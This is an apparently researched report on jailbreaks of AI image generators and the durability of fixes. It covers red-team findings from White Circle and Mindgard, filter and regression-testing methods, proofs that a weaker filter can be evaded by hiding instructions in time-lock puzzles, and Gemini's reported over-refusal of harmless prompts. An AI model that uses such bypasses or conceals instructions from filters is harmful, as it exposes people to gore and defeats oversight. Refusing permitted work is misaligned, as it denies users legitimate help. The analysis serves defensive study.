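OpenAI and White Circle could both be right. A fixed set of prompts shows whether a new model handles known problems as well as the old one did. An adaptive search looks for the new model's weak points, which may lie outside the fixed set. Another difference is that OpenAI tested its whole safety system, while White Circle sent its requests through a public programming interface, according to Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026). Someone using ChatGPT also has to get past the chat model.

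Dmitrii Kharlapenko of White Circle told reporters that the field has no agreed minimum standard for measuring this kind of weakness. His firm would benefit from more demand for testing, but he is right that claims about regressions are hard to settle without a shared standard.

The longer trend is also more encouraging than the latest change. DALL·E 3, from 2023, failed on 13.3% of the nudity attempts. GPT-Image-2 failed on 3.3% and Flare on 7.8%, so Flare lost a little less than half of the improvement.

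### What the comparison implies about violence

The comparison between versions covers only nudity, so it supports conclusions about violence only by analogy. The analogy is weak because a model can evidently filter nudity strictly and graphic violence fairly loosely. GPT-Image-2 had the lowest failure rate of the three older models on nudity, but it failed 19.1% of the time on graphic violence, compared with 5.4% for DALL·E 3.

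Taken at face value, those two figures show that OpenAI's protection against violence got much worse between 2023 and 2026, but the comparison is uncertain. White Circle used a different language model to write the violent requests for DALL·E 3 because the usual one had produced too few successes. The switch probably raised DALL·E 3's figure, so the true gap may be larger. The violence figures are also less reliable than those for nudity. Kharlapenko and colleagues didn't check every violent picture that their automated judge flagged, but estimated how many flags were false alarms and adjusted the totals. Human reviewers also agreed with each other less often about violence, partly because they had to decide whether a red liquid was blood.

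OpenAI's rules also changed in the meantime. If the newer model draws some violent scenes because OpenAI now permits them, a tester with a stricter definition would count those scenes as failures. The figures don't distinguish such cases from a loss of protection.

OpenAI's Sora 2 produced violent videos in October 2025, although red-teamers had tested the original Sora for violence and gore. Testing one version therefore doesn't establish how the next will behave. Still, the protections didn't necessarily get weaker, because the original Sora might have made the same videos if as many people had asked for them. Some weaknesses that seem new after a popular launch were already there, but too few people had used the earlier version to find them.

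### The same weakness in another company's product

Mindgard's request worked on ChatGPT and, according to the firm, on Grok, although Grok refused when Axios tried it. If Mindgard is right, this is also not a case of a blocked bypass returning, because Grok's maker had never claimed to have fixed the weakness and OpenAI's patches to ChatGPT do not protect Grok.

A request that works on one company's chatbot can work on another's because companies build their products in similar ways. They train their image models on similar pictures and their chat models to be helpful in similar ways, and most judge requests by their text. A request that leaves the subject open exploits this shared design. White Circle found that all three older models produced some forbidden pictures in every category it tested, including graphic violence, which also suggests that the problem is general.

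Sometimes two products use the same model but filter requests separately. Microsoft's Image Creator and OpenAI's ChatGPT both used DALL·E 3, so the model could draw the same images for both companies' customers. Each company decided which requests to block in its own product, so neither tighter filters in ChatGPT nor Microsoft's list of blocked terms would make the other company's product safer.

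Even a single company can offer the same model with different levels of protection. Kharlapenko and colleagues note that developers who use OpenAI's image models can choose between two moderation settings, the lower of which is much more permissive. ChatGPT might refuse to make a violent picture that an app built on the same model produces. The app's developer may have chosen the lower setting, but to a user it would look as if a blocked bypass had come back.

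### When the company changes its rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* replaced a general rule against "not safe for work" content in 2024 with a narrower one on extreme gore in 2025. If a horror artist gets a picture under the second version that was refused under the first, the artist hasn't found a bypass and OpenAI has no fault to fix. A better filter wouldn't resolve objections to the new rule itself.

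Outside testers can easily confuse a looser rule with a weak guardrail. In *OpenAI Has Improved Its Image Gen*, Furze (2025) tried ChatGPT's new image generator in March 2025, when OpenAI was moving to more permissive rules. The generator would start drawing a nude and stop partway, so he inferred that OpenAI checked both the words and the picture as it was being drawn. Furze called the guardrails "spurious" and asked how long it would be before OpenAI removed them. He also found the generator fairly tame, with no extreme violence.

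His fear hasn't come true so far. OpenAI still checked both prompts and finished pictures in September 2026, and those checks blocked most of the sexual prompts in its test. The company has loosened its rules in some areas while expanding the systems that enforce the rest. So when ChatGPT produces a picture it once refused to make, it makes sense to compare the old and new rules before looking for a technical failure.

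This also complicates tests that run for several years. If testers keep the 2024 definition of a forbidden picture, they will record more and more failures as the rules loosen, even if the guardrails work perfectly. If they update the definition, they can't easily compare the new results with the old ones. The best solution is probably to keep the old pictures and judge them again under the new rule.

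### Narrow blocks are quick, cheap and easy to check

A company that learns of a jailbreak from a journalist has to respond within days. In that time it can add a term to a blocklist or train a classifier to recognise the reported prompt. Retraining the image model takes much longer, costs more, and may make its other pictures worse. Microsoft added blocks after the press took up Jones's complaint, and OpenAI took further action after the BBC contacted it. Neither company has explained its choice, but a company working to that deadline would probably choose a narrow block.

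A narrow block also appears to work when the company runs the most obvious test, which is to send the reported prompt again. But the block was designed around that prompt, so the chatbot's refusal is very little evidence that it will refuse rewordings. In the *T2I-RiskyPrompt* tests, a keyword list that stopped every original prompt about bloody content let through more than half of them after the most effective rewording.

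Narrow blocks work on the requests they target and are worth using. Kharlapenko and colleagues observe that companies have often patched prompts that used to work. When they tried several older attack methods on DALL·E 3, three produced no forbidden pictures that human reviewers could confirm.

Patches may be only part of the reason older attacks now seem to fail, because some of those attacks never worked as well as reported. Automated judges in some earlier studies flagged pictures that people considered harmless, which inflated the success rates. When the researchers rescored one run, its success rate fell from 73% to 7% for the same pictures.

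### The model can still draw the scene

Blocking a request doesn't change what the image model can draw. If the model has learned to draw a convincing injury, the user only needs to find another request that gets it to draw one. White Circle still got graphic violence from DALL·E 3 in 2026, about three years after its release, even though DALL·E 3 was the model behind the Image Creator scandal and OpenAI had had plenty of time to add filters. The 5.4% rate is low for a search designed to break the rules, so the filters helped.

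Companies have a good reason to leave a model able to draw wounds, because some permitted pictures need them, such as a battlefield for a history lesson, a horror poster or an illustration in a first-aid manual. They have less reason to leave it able to draw many sexual pictures, which most of these companies forbid almost entirely. This makes violent pictures harder than sexual ones to prevent by removing the model's ability to draw them.

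New models also draw better. OpenAI warns that Images 2.5 is more realistic than its predecessor and, without safeguards, could make more convincing deepfakes. A violent picture that gets past such a model's guardrails is likely to be more disturbing or more useful for deception than one from the old model. A product could therefore let through the same share of forbidden pictures as before and still do more harm.

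### New models and old filters

White Circle offers two explanations for the rise between versions but has no evidence for either. According to Watson, the firm says a more capable model may be better at following unusual instructions, or the companies may have focused more on new abilities than on safety. EURweb adds that changes in the image models or the moderation could be responsible, but this doesn't narrow down the cause much.

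Better instruction-following is a plausible explanation. Part of an old model's apparent safety can come from incompetence, and a better model completes the same request. OmniGen2, for example, produced fewer harmful pictures over a long series of edits, probably because it lost track of the edits. OpenAI promotes Images 2.5 partly for following instructions better across several turns (Willison, 2026, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*), and Google describes Nano Banana 2.1 as better at keeping people and objects consistent. These improvements help honest users, but they can also let a new model draw a forbidden picture without losing any guardrail, if the old model had no guardrail against it and failed only because it misunderstood the request.

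Filters can also become less effective when a company releases a new image model. The company trains its output classifier on examples of forbidden pictures, many of which will come from existing models. If the new model draws injuries more realistically or in a different style, the classifier may recognise them less well. The safety system for Images 2.5 has the same foundations as the one for Images 2.0. OpenAI says that it keeps retraining the classifier and has added safeguards for new risks. This should reduce the problem but can't eliminate it, because no one knows all of a new model's failures until people start to use it.

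OpenAI's figures allow a rough test of this idea. If every block counts as a catch, the filters stopped about 90% of the forbidden violent pictures from Images 2.0, compared with 86% for one new model, Flare, and 96% for the other, Sunburst. These results are mixed, and the estimates are too rough to confirm the idea or rule it out.

One change in the same test is too large to be chance. OpenAI's system blocked about a quarter fewer violent prompts with Flare than with Images 2.0, and correspondingly more of them ended in a safe picture. The new model may draw milder pictures from the same prompts, or the filters may have stopped blocking some harmless pictures. Either would be good for users. But if the model has become milder, the product now depends more on what the model tends to draw, which changes when the company replaces it.

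### Some harms get more attention than others

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker reported that jailbreaking the same model took roughly five hours for a narrow set of biological misuse requests but about ten minutes for other harmful categories. The speaker attributed the difference to companies concentrating their investment on preventing a few kinds of harm.

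This concerns answers rather than pictures, and the speaker's times were approximate. Still, OpenAI seems to have similar priorities for images. It applies a special biological safety policy to all inputs to and outputs from Images 2.5, while the model's system card describes nothing as thorough for gore.

Investing more in preventing help with weapons than in preventing violent pictures is defensible, since of the two, only a weapon could kill many people. But it makes a fault involving violent pictures more likely to get a quick block than a lasting repair, so variants will keep appearing for longer. A product can also do well in a company's safety report and still embarrass the company within days if the report concentrates on the harms that received the investment.

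### What a broad block costs

A company could avoid many variants by blocking everything that resembles a reported bypass. White Circle showed how effective this can be in an experiment that kept the same image model and changed only the score at which a moderation filter blocked a picture for nudity. Two attack methods that had succeeded 8% and 13% of the time under the permissive setting failed every time under the strict one.

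The strict setting blocked a picture at a score of 0.05, while the permissive one blocked it only at 0.85. A filter as strict as the first would presumably block many pictures of swimsuits and classical paintings. An equally strict filter for violence would block requests from surgeons, historians and crime novelists more often, because permitted and forbidden violence look more alike.

Gemini may be an example of this. Google seems to have made the app stricter in late August 2026, according to The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), a post on a blog devoted to the drawbacks of AI. Users complained on Google's forums that the app refused fiction mentioning blood or injury, and sometimes suggested a crisis helpline when they mentioned blood. One user said that it treated a question about converting a document's format as a security risk. The app's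 rating in the Google Play store fell from 4.66 to 3.86 in the reviews that followed the update.

The complaints are believable, but they are weak evidence of how much Gemini changed. The blog collected them from forums, where people who have just lost a piece of writing are far more likely to post than people who noticed nothing. It took the ratings from another website, and a rating can fall for many reasons. Google's release notes mentioned only advances in its models, so the company hasn't confirmed that it tightened a filter. The update might have made the chat model itself refuse more often, which would look the same to users as a stricter filter.

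Most of the complaints also concern text rather than pictures. The main exception is a report of 26 tests by a user who found that Gemini blocked harmless character descriptions but allowed sexually explicit drawings. The blog gives two dates for this report, 9 August and 9 September, and the second is a day after the blog post appeared. This is a reason not to rely on the report's details, though it doesn't make the report false.

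If the report is right, a stricter threshold can't be the whole explanation, because tightening a filter should produce more wrongful refusals and fewer misses. Plenty of both suggests that the filter is bad at distinguishing permitted requests from forbidden ones, or that Google applies different checks to text and pictures and tightened only one of them. Someone could find out by sending the same permitted and forbidden requests before and after an update. Google is best placed to do this, but its model cards for image generation don't give refusal rates, so outsiders have to infer what happened from complaints.

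The complaints show why a broad block may not last. Wrongful refusals annoy paying customers immediately, and they complain in public. People who get violent pictures through a looser filter have no reason to complain, so those pictures mostly go unnoticed. A company under that pressure is likely to relax the block after a while, and even a bypass it had really stopped could then start working again. This is the most direct way for a blocked bypass to return, though none of the cases from Microsoft, OpenAI or Google clearly followed this course.

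## Which repairs last, and can guardrails ever be complete?

A lasting repair has to keep working when users reword the blocked request and when the company replaces its image model. Developers have five better options than blocking particular phrases, which act on different parts of the product. The table compares them roughly, and some of its entries are based on reasoning rather than tests.

| Repair | What it changes | After a rewording | After a new image model |
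|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | What the image model learns | Should still work | Developer must filter again |
| Concept erasure | The finished image model | May fail | Developer must erase again |
| Judging the conversation and picture together | The checks around the model | Should still work | Should still work, with some retraining |
| Training a filter on generated variants | The prompt filter | Works on similar requests | Should still work |
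| Rerunning old bypasses | Nothing directly | Finds only known wordings | Reveals lost protection |

### Removing violent pictures from the training data

OpenAI tried the most thorough of these repairs early, removing violent and sexual pictures from hundreds of millions of captioned images before it trained DALL·E 2, its 2022 image model. OpenAI said at the time that without this step the model would learn to produce graphic pictures on request, and might even produce them for requests that seemed innocuous. ChatGPT produced a realistic corpse for Mindgard when a vague request left the subject open, and an image model trained on few such pictures is less likely to do that.

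OpenAI trained one classifier for violent pictures and another for sexual ones, starting from a few hundred labelled examples for each. People then labelled harder cases. They checked pictures the classifiers had flagged, to reduce false alarms, and pictures similar to ones the classifiers had missed, to find more of the same kind. OpenAI set the final threshold to remove too many pictures rather than too few, because it could train the model on more later, whereas making a model forget something is much harder.

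To measure the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained one copy of GLIDE, an earlier image model, on all the data and another on the filtered data. The second copy generally produced less graphic and explicit content when asked for it, but OpenAI didn't publish a figure for the difference.

The filter removed about 5% of the collection. That must have been at least ten million pictures, most of which broke no rule. The filter also changed what the model drew for unrelated requests. When OpenAI asked for a chief executive, the unfiltered model drew more men than women, while the filtered model drew almost only men. The filter had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. One of OpenAI's explanations was that the collection may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men. That explanation concerns sexual pictures, so a filter for violence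 alone could distort the data differently, for instance by removing news photographs from countries at war.

OpenAI corrected most of the imbalance by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. A separate classifier estimated how likely each picture was to come from the unfiltered collection rather than the filtered one. A picture rated 80% was of a kind that the filter had mostly removed, so it counted four times (0.8 divided by 0.2). After this correction, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original values.

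This repair didn't last because OpenAI chose to loosen its broad training-data filters for DALL·E 3, partly to get more data and partly because the pictures they removed included a disproportionate number of women. Each new model starts from a new decision about its data, so the protection lasts only as long as the company accepts its drawbacks, including weaker results on permitted pictures that need convincing wounds.

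Evidence from biology is more favourable but has a different limit. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of protein models was effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples. Someone who downloads a model can fine-tune it to put back what the developer left out. Typing requests into ChatGPT can't do this, so data filtering should hold up better for a chatbot that runs on the company's own computers than the protein result suggests.

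### Erasing a subject from a finished model

Concept erasure alters a trained model so that it no longer draws a particular subject. In a common form, the developer trains the model a little further so that, when a description mentions the subject, the model turns noise into a picture as it would for a neutral description. The developer tries to leave its response to all other descriptions unchanged. This takes far less computing than training a new model, and the developer can do it after discovering a problem.

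This training is weak because it works through descriptions. The model may stop connecting a word with a kind of picture but still be able to draw it, and another description may still produce it. *Modal Aphasia* reports a similar gap in refusal training, which also depends on examples covering the ways people might refer to a subject.

Violence is also harder to erase than a named cartoon character, which has a fairly fixed appearance. Violence includes injuries, weapons, bodies and threatening scenes, which overlap with many permitted pictures. A model that can no longer depict blood may well depict spilled wine badly too. Zhang and colleagues tested ways of making Stable Diffusion 1.4 safer and found that the amount of wider damage depended on the method.

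Researchers have developed concept erasure mainly on open models like Stable Diffusion, because they can modify those models directly. Its effects are harder to predict on a commercial system that uses one model for both text and pictures. Erasing violent imagery from such a model might make it worse at discussing violence or recognising it in an uploaded photograph.

### Judging the conversation and the picture together

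A checker that reviews both the whole conversation and the finished picture can notice things that neither the picture nor the last message would reveal. In Mindgard's case, the picture showed a dead woman, although the conversation included no upload and no mention of a violent subject. That mismatch is suspicious even if the checker can't tell whether the picture alone is gory enough to break the rule.

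The same information can prevent over-refusal. A picture of dead soldiers looks more acceptable if the user has spent the past half hour preparing a lesson on the First World War. The information should also help guard against harm from a series of edits. In Lee and colleagues' tests, serial edits led GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 to produce more harmful pictures than single requests did.

The best recent evidence that judging messages in context works comes from text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a chat model released in September, describes tests on conversations about violent activities and self-harm in which typically no single message revealed a harmful intention. Astra did significantly better than earlier models on all of them. OpenAI also ran these tests with a safeguard that combines warning signs from a user's separate conversations, so opening a new chat would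 not be enough to get a split request past it. *Path to Astra* lists better handling of such context among the model's improvements.

These checks take more computing than checking a single message, and checks across conversations require the company to keep and analyse a record of what each person has asked. That is a considerable intrusion on privacy to block gore, which OpenAI's rules treat more leniently than most other forbidden content.

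The user also writes half of the conversation, so every message is another chance to mislead the checker. A false claim to be a history teacher might get a picture past a checker that is given the conversation, but would make no difference to one that is given only the picture. A company could reduce this risk by letting context make the checker stricter by any amount but limiting how lenient it can become, so that no stated purpose would permit the most realistic pictures of torture. OpenAI does something like this for text, though only to add strictness, having trained Astra to refuse more readily when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk.

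### Turning one report into a family of variants

A company usually hears about a jailbreak through one or two examples, while users can invent hundreds of variants. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a filter could learn to recognise the whole family of variants from a single example. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. All the tests used text.

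The researchers gave the defence one successful example of each of six published jailbreaking strategies. For each strategy, a language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations that used the same approach but had different harmful aims. The researchers used these imitations, along with harmless questions that real people had asked ChatGPT, to retrain a classifier that checked requests before they reached the chat model.

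Averaged over three chat models, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%, and of attacks using altered strategies it had not seen by 93.6%. The researchers also had a language model write text-matching rules, which work like a more flexible blocklist. These rules worked well against the original strategies but lost much more of their effect against the altered ones than the classifier did.

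The number of generated examples mattered a great deal, and companies can produce more of them cheaply. The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless questions than before. The test probably made this result look somewhat better than it is, because the harmless questions used for training and testing came from the same collection. The classifier may have become better at recognising that collection rather than harmless questions in general.

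Even after a 93.6% reduction, an attacker who keeps trying may still succeed. If the altered attacks worked 60% of the time before the repair, they would work about 4% of the time afterwards, and someone who made 50 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of at least one success. If the original strategies also started at 60%, their rate would fall to about 0.24%, and the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 11%.

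The researchers also chose the altered versions in advance. A real attacker can learn from each refusal and look for whatever the new filter misses, so the lasting benefit is probably smaller than 93.6%. The method can't start until someone notices the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assumed that a company could identify harmful answers by reviewing them later, but not while the chatbot was sending them. An image product has an advantage here because the user receives nothing until the picture is finished, so the output check can block the picture and flag the request that led to it.

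If applied to pictures, the method would suit requests that describe violence indirectly, because the imitations would share recognisable features. It would suit Mindgard's request less well, because many harmless messages also refer to a picture that the user forgot to attach, and a filter trained on 1,000 imitations might start blocking those messages.

OpenAI has since trained the chat model itself to resist jailbreak attempts generated by GPT-Red, its automated attacker. In tests of jailbreaks for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This evidence also comes from text, and from OpenAI's own tests.

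### Rerunning every old bypass

Regression testing means sending old bypasses to a new version before releasing it. Unlike the repairs, it can show a company that an earlier fix has stopped working while there is still time to act, though it doesn't repair anything itself.

OpenAI used regression testing on Astra to check its resistance to jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. The company also published results on a fixed set of attacks that included violence, written by attacker models instructed to jailbreak its past chat models. Half of the attacks came from an attacker model whose work OpenAI hadn't used in training, a sensible precaution because a model that had memorized the old attacks could otherwise score well without being safer. Astra refused most of the attacks. Its predecessors did worse, as OpenAI expected, because the attacks were designed to defeat them. The comparison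 therefore exaggerates how much safer Astra is in ordinary use.

OpenAI ran a second kind of test, in which an automated attacker read the model's replies and changed its approach, to find weaknesses that a fixed test set would miss. The model passed only if it resisted all of a given number of attempts, which is the right standard for an attacker who needs to succeed only once. Both tests covered the chat model's text answers without the classifiers used alongside it in the product.

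Doing the same for pictures would take longer, though not much longer. Ruling out a 2% success rate takes 149 refusals in a row, so a company with 500 old bypasses would need about 75,000 attempts. If each took six seconds, the fastest time reported for OpenAI's newest image system, one copy of the system would need about five days, and a hundred copies would need a little more than an hour. Judging the results could take longer, because every picture that gets through has to be checked against the current rule.

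The list of old bypasses has to include their variants, and the company should run each request both with and without the filters. Otherwise a surviving blocklist entry could hide that the new model has lost all its other protection.

### Can a filter judge everything by its meaning?

All these repairs leave some chance of failure, and two groups of researchers have tried to prove that every filter must. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) studied rules about what a text means, such as a ban on instructions for committing a crime. These rules are harder to enforce than rules about exact words, which a program can check by searching for the words.

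Glukhov and colleagues began with computer programs. According to Rice's theorem, a mathematical result from the 1950s, no general method can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has some property, such as being malware. A filter that had to judge all programs by what they do would therefore sometimes fail. The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't technically apply to real computers. It also has little to do with pictures, because they aren't programs.

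Their other proof covers outputs of limited length and is closer to real chatbots. It makes three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible change to its answer that the user describes, such as a code.
- The user may know how to reverse the change, and the filter doesn't know whether this is so.
- A forbidden text remains forbidden after the change, because the user can recover it.

Suppose a model could give only two answers, one harmless and one forbidden, and the user had told it to swap them. The harmless answer would then stand for the forbidden one, so a filter without access to the user's instruction couldn't safely allow either. The same argument works for any number of answers. Any permitted text could encode a forbidden one, so the filter has to allow everything or nothing.

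The researchers also describe a more practical problem, in which someone collects several permitted answers in separate conversations and combines them into something forbidden. Even a perfect filter on answers would allow them all, because no single answer breaks a rule, though the user must know how to combine them.

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that companies should treat the problem as one of computer security and add measures such as access controls and user monitoring. They also describe a guardrail that would work by allowing only outputs from a list approved in advance. A complete guardrail is therefore possible, but an image chatbot that used it could only return pictures from that list and would lose most of its usefulness.

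### Can a filter be weaker than the model it guards?

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a harmful request can be hidden from a filter just because the filter has less computing power than the model. A company wants its filter to be faster and cheaper to run than the model, since otherwise it could use the filter's technology to do the model's job.

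The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a coded message that is quick to create but takes a fixed amount of computing time to solve. Cryptographers believe such puzzles exist but haven't proved it. An attacker hides a harmful instruction in a puzzle, then hides the puzzle in the word choices of an ordinary-looking request. The model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter has too little to tell the request from an innocent one. This requires innocent requests to be varied enough that odd word choices don't stand out.

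Ball and colleagues conclude that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent requests, there is some model that no prompt filter can protect if the filter runs much faster than the model. They had to invent this model, which looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds, and they call its behaviour contrived. They also prove stronger versions in which slower, more powerful filters fail too, but there the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key. The result extends to filters that rewrite a request instead of rejecting it, as ChatGPT's chat model often does, as long as a hidden mark in the text could survive the rewriting.

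The proof deserves attention even though its model is artificial. The researchers point to a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that people considered a theoretical curiosity until an attacker used it to steal over $60 million in 2016. The mismatch between filter and model that worried Wei and colleagues is a milder and much more common version of the problem in the proof.

Ball and colleagues also proved a limit for filters that check finished answers. For every model, they constructed a second model and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful answers from the first model's answers, even if the filter has more computing time than either model. Their realistic example is a business plan that would subtly exclude certain kinds of customer, where the harm depends on consequences that are hard to foresee from the text.

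### What the proofs leave open for pictures

Both papers show that certain filters can't catch everything, but neither shows how hard it is to find a bypass in a real product. In Ball and colleagues' artificial model, the bypass is easy to write only because the researchers built the model to respond to it. Someone attacking ChatGPT has to search for one. Whether that search takes five minutes or five months matters greatly in practice, and a proof that a bypass exists can't establish how long it will take.

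The proofs also don't imply that a check on the finished picture must fail. Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to build where harmful outputs are easy to identify. Visible gore isn't quite that easy to judge, because context matters and people disagree about borderline cases. But the violence in a realistic picture of a mutilated body is easier to recognize than the harm in a cunning business plan.

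Glukhov and colleagues' argument has a similar problem, because they assume that a forbidden text is still forbidden when encoded. This is reasonable for instructions, which a criminal can decode and use. But a gory picture harms an unprepared viewer by being visible, and if the model scrambled it, that viewer would see only coloured specks. The argument therefore applies to determined users, who could unscramble the picture, but not to a child who copies a joke from a friend.

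A user could also combine several permitted pictures in ordinary editing software, and a check on each picture couldn't prevent that. But the user would do much of the work and need some skill to make the result convincing.

The theory is more relevant to rules about purpose, since no filter can tell from a picture what a user plans to do with it, however much computing time it has. A company can use a good output check to enforce a ban on showing extreme gore fairly well, but not a ban on misleading people about a war.

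Current guardrails are still far from these theoretical limits. In April, OpenAI's output check for Images 2.0 missed about one in eight forbidden pictures in standard mode, even though none were hidden with cryptography. Better classifiers and clearer rules could presumably reduce that share a great deal before the theoretical limits became the main obstacle.

### Every system breaks, but some take much longer

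The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives the best-known measurements of how hard jailbreaks are to find. The Institute has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems and found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested. The Institute defines this as an attack that works across a range of harmful requests and gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

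An expert needed 10 minutes to bypass one system's safeguards by finding and applying a weakness that was already public. For another system, released six months later, experts needed more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and had to invent a new attack. Both tests used text requests for help with biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. Because the comparison involves only two systems, it shows that strong safeguards are possible but doesn't measure how much the average product improved.

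The UK AI Security Institute often found jailbreaks for other subjects far more easily, and some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. The institute suggests that subjects with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend, because a strict filter inconveniences fewer people. By that reasoning, violent pictures should be fairly hard to defend against, so the seven-hour figure is a poor guide to how well systems resist requests for gore.

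The Institute also found that more capable models weren't much harder to jailbreak. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack, and the effort a company had put into its defences mattered more. Companies can therefore do more about the problem than the impossibility proofs might suggest, but users can't expect a newer model to be safer simply because it is more capable. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the same month, Xander Davies of the Institute said that models anyone can download were 15 times easier to compromise than models that companies keep on their own computers.

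More recent tests by other organisations show an equally wide range. In July 2026, FAR.AI attacked four leading models with an automated toolkit and estimated the cost to an attacker of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts this cost at $58 for Grok 4.5 across all the subjects tested, and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost over $14,000. The requests concerned chemical, biological and cyber attacks, among other weapons-related subjects, and none were for violent pictures.

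FAR.AI's two clean results are consistent with the Institute's finding that every system breaks, because the toolkit recombined a limited set of known techniques and the main estimates assumed an attacker who made little effort. For some models, adding expertise produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also says that every weakness it found has a defence that some other developer already uses. If so, much of the difference between products comes from which defences companies have chosen to install.

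The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, has newer figures. Its November 2026 reports put the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These rates are low, but if every attempt had the same independent chance, 50 attempts would succeed at least once about half the time against the OpenAI model and 95% of the time against Google's. In practice some requests are much harder than others, so the true figures will differ. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* also reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

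Once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can use it without repeating the work. The 10-minute attack was quick because somebody else had already published the weakness, and FAR.AI found building blocks for some of its jailbreaks on public forums within about 15 minutes. Seven hours of expert work may put off most people who want a violent picture, but if the expert posts the result online, the next person can copy it in seconds. After that, protection depends on how soon the company hears about the bypass and whether it blocks the variants too.

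## Who handles a reported failure, and what does the law require?

How soon a company hears about a bypass depends partly on whether the finder knows where to report it and has a reason to do so. Bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting faults, accept reports of ways to break into other people's ChatGPT accounts, but someone who finds a way to make ChatGPT draw a corpse usually has to report it through an online form or by email, without payment.

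### Where a report goes

OpenAI pays up to $20,000 for a security fault reported through Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programs. OpenAI's rules there exclude jailbreaks because they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and tell people to report them on a separate form. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a second bounty, for safety problems, but it also excludes jailbreaks. It mostly covers other problems, such as hidden text that tricks an AI agent into leaking its user's data, and such an attack must work at least half the time to qualify.

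OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete remedy. Mindgard's request about a missing picture might have qualified, since people copying a similar joke could see gore without wanting to, and making ChatGPT ask for the picture is about as discrete as jailbreak remedies get. But OpenAI also excludes general bypasses of its content rules that have no demonstrable safety or abuse impact, and it could decide that a bypass producing a gory picture has none.

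The other companies make much the same distinction. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google thinks a reward programme is the wrong format for content problems and asks people to report them inside the product. xAI, which makes Grok, directs jailbreak reports to a safety mailbox, where Mindgard's report got an automated reply. It ties its bounty payments to security impact. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks and harmful content from its general bounty and gives a separate email address for reporting them.

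| Company | Does the general bounty cover content jailbreaks? | Where to report one | Jailbreaks with their own bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No, with possible exceptions | Online form | Biological misuse, up to $50,000 |
| Google | No | Inside the product | None found |
| xAI | Only with a security impact | Safety mailbox | None found |
| Anthropic | No | Email address | Biological misuse, up to $35,000 |

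The last column weakens OpenAI's argument that jailbreaks don't suit a bounty. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its top reward for a universal jailbreak on biological risks and made that private programme permanent. Under its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), Anthropic gives accepted participants a set of harmful biological questions and pays according to how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. Both companies decided in advance what would count as success, which made the problem discrete.

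They could do the same for gore with a fixed list of forbidden scenes, although the results would be harder to judge. The main obstacle is probably that companies give gore a lower priority.

### How a software fault gets closed

OpenAI's policy for handling reports of ordinary software faults does not cover jailbreaks. Under the policy, the company aims to acknowledge a report within three business days (OpenAI, 2025). Its security team then investigates, asks the finder to keep the details private during the repair, and agrees a publication date once a solution is in place. For some faults, the company also assigns a number in the CVE list, a public catalogue that lets everyone refer to the same fault. Mindgard's finding is a jailbreak, so it has no CVE entry that anyone could mark as open or closed.

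A programmer repairing ordinary software can often find the faulty code, write a test that fails, change the code and watch the test pass. Engineers can trace several reports to one cause. Anthropic pays a single bounty for multiple faults that share an underlying cause, and warns that it may close some reports about its coding tool as duplicates because it is already working on a broader fix. Software patches can be incomplete too, but the engineers know which code they changed and what it was supposed to do.

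A jailbreak is hard to declare fixed because users can reword it indefinitely, each wording may work only some of the time, and the company may allow the same picture in another context. "Fixed" could mean that OpenAI has blocked the reported sentence, that it has blocked most rewordings, or that the model no longer tends to draw gore when a request leaves the subject open. OpenAI and Mindgard could therefore both be telling the truth if OpenAI says it has added safeguards and Mindgard says the jailbreak still works.

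A more useful closing statement would give the product version, the variants tried, the number of attempts and the failure rate those attempts rule out. For example, a company could report that it tried each of 40 rewordings 149 times, independently, and got no forbidden pictures. That would rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 2% for any one rewording. The statement would no longer apply once the company changed the model or its filters.

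In practice, the company judges whether the fault has been fixed, and the finder can only retry the bypass, as Mindgard did. Both have a commercial interest in the result. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's reporting rules assign an independent party to check the fix.

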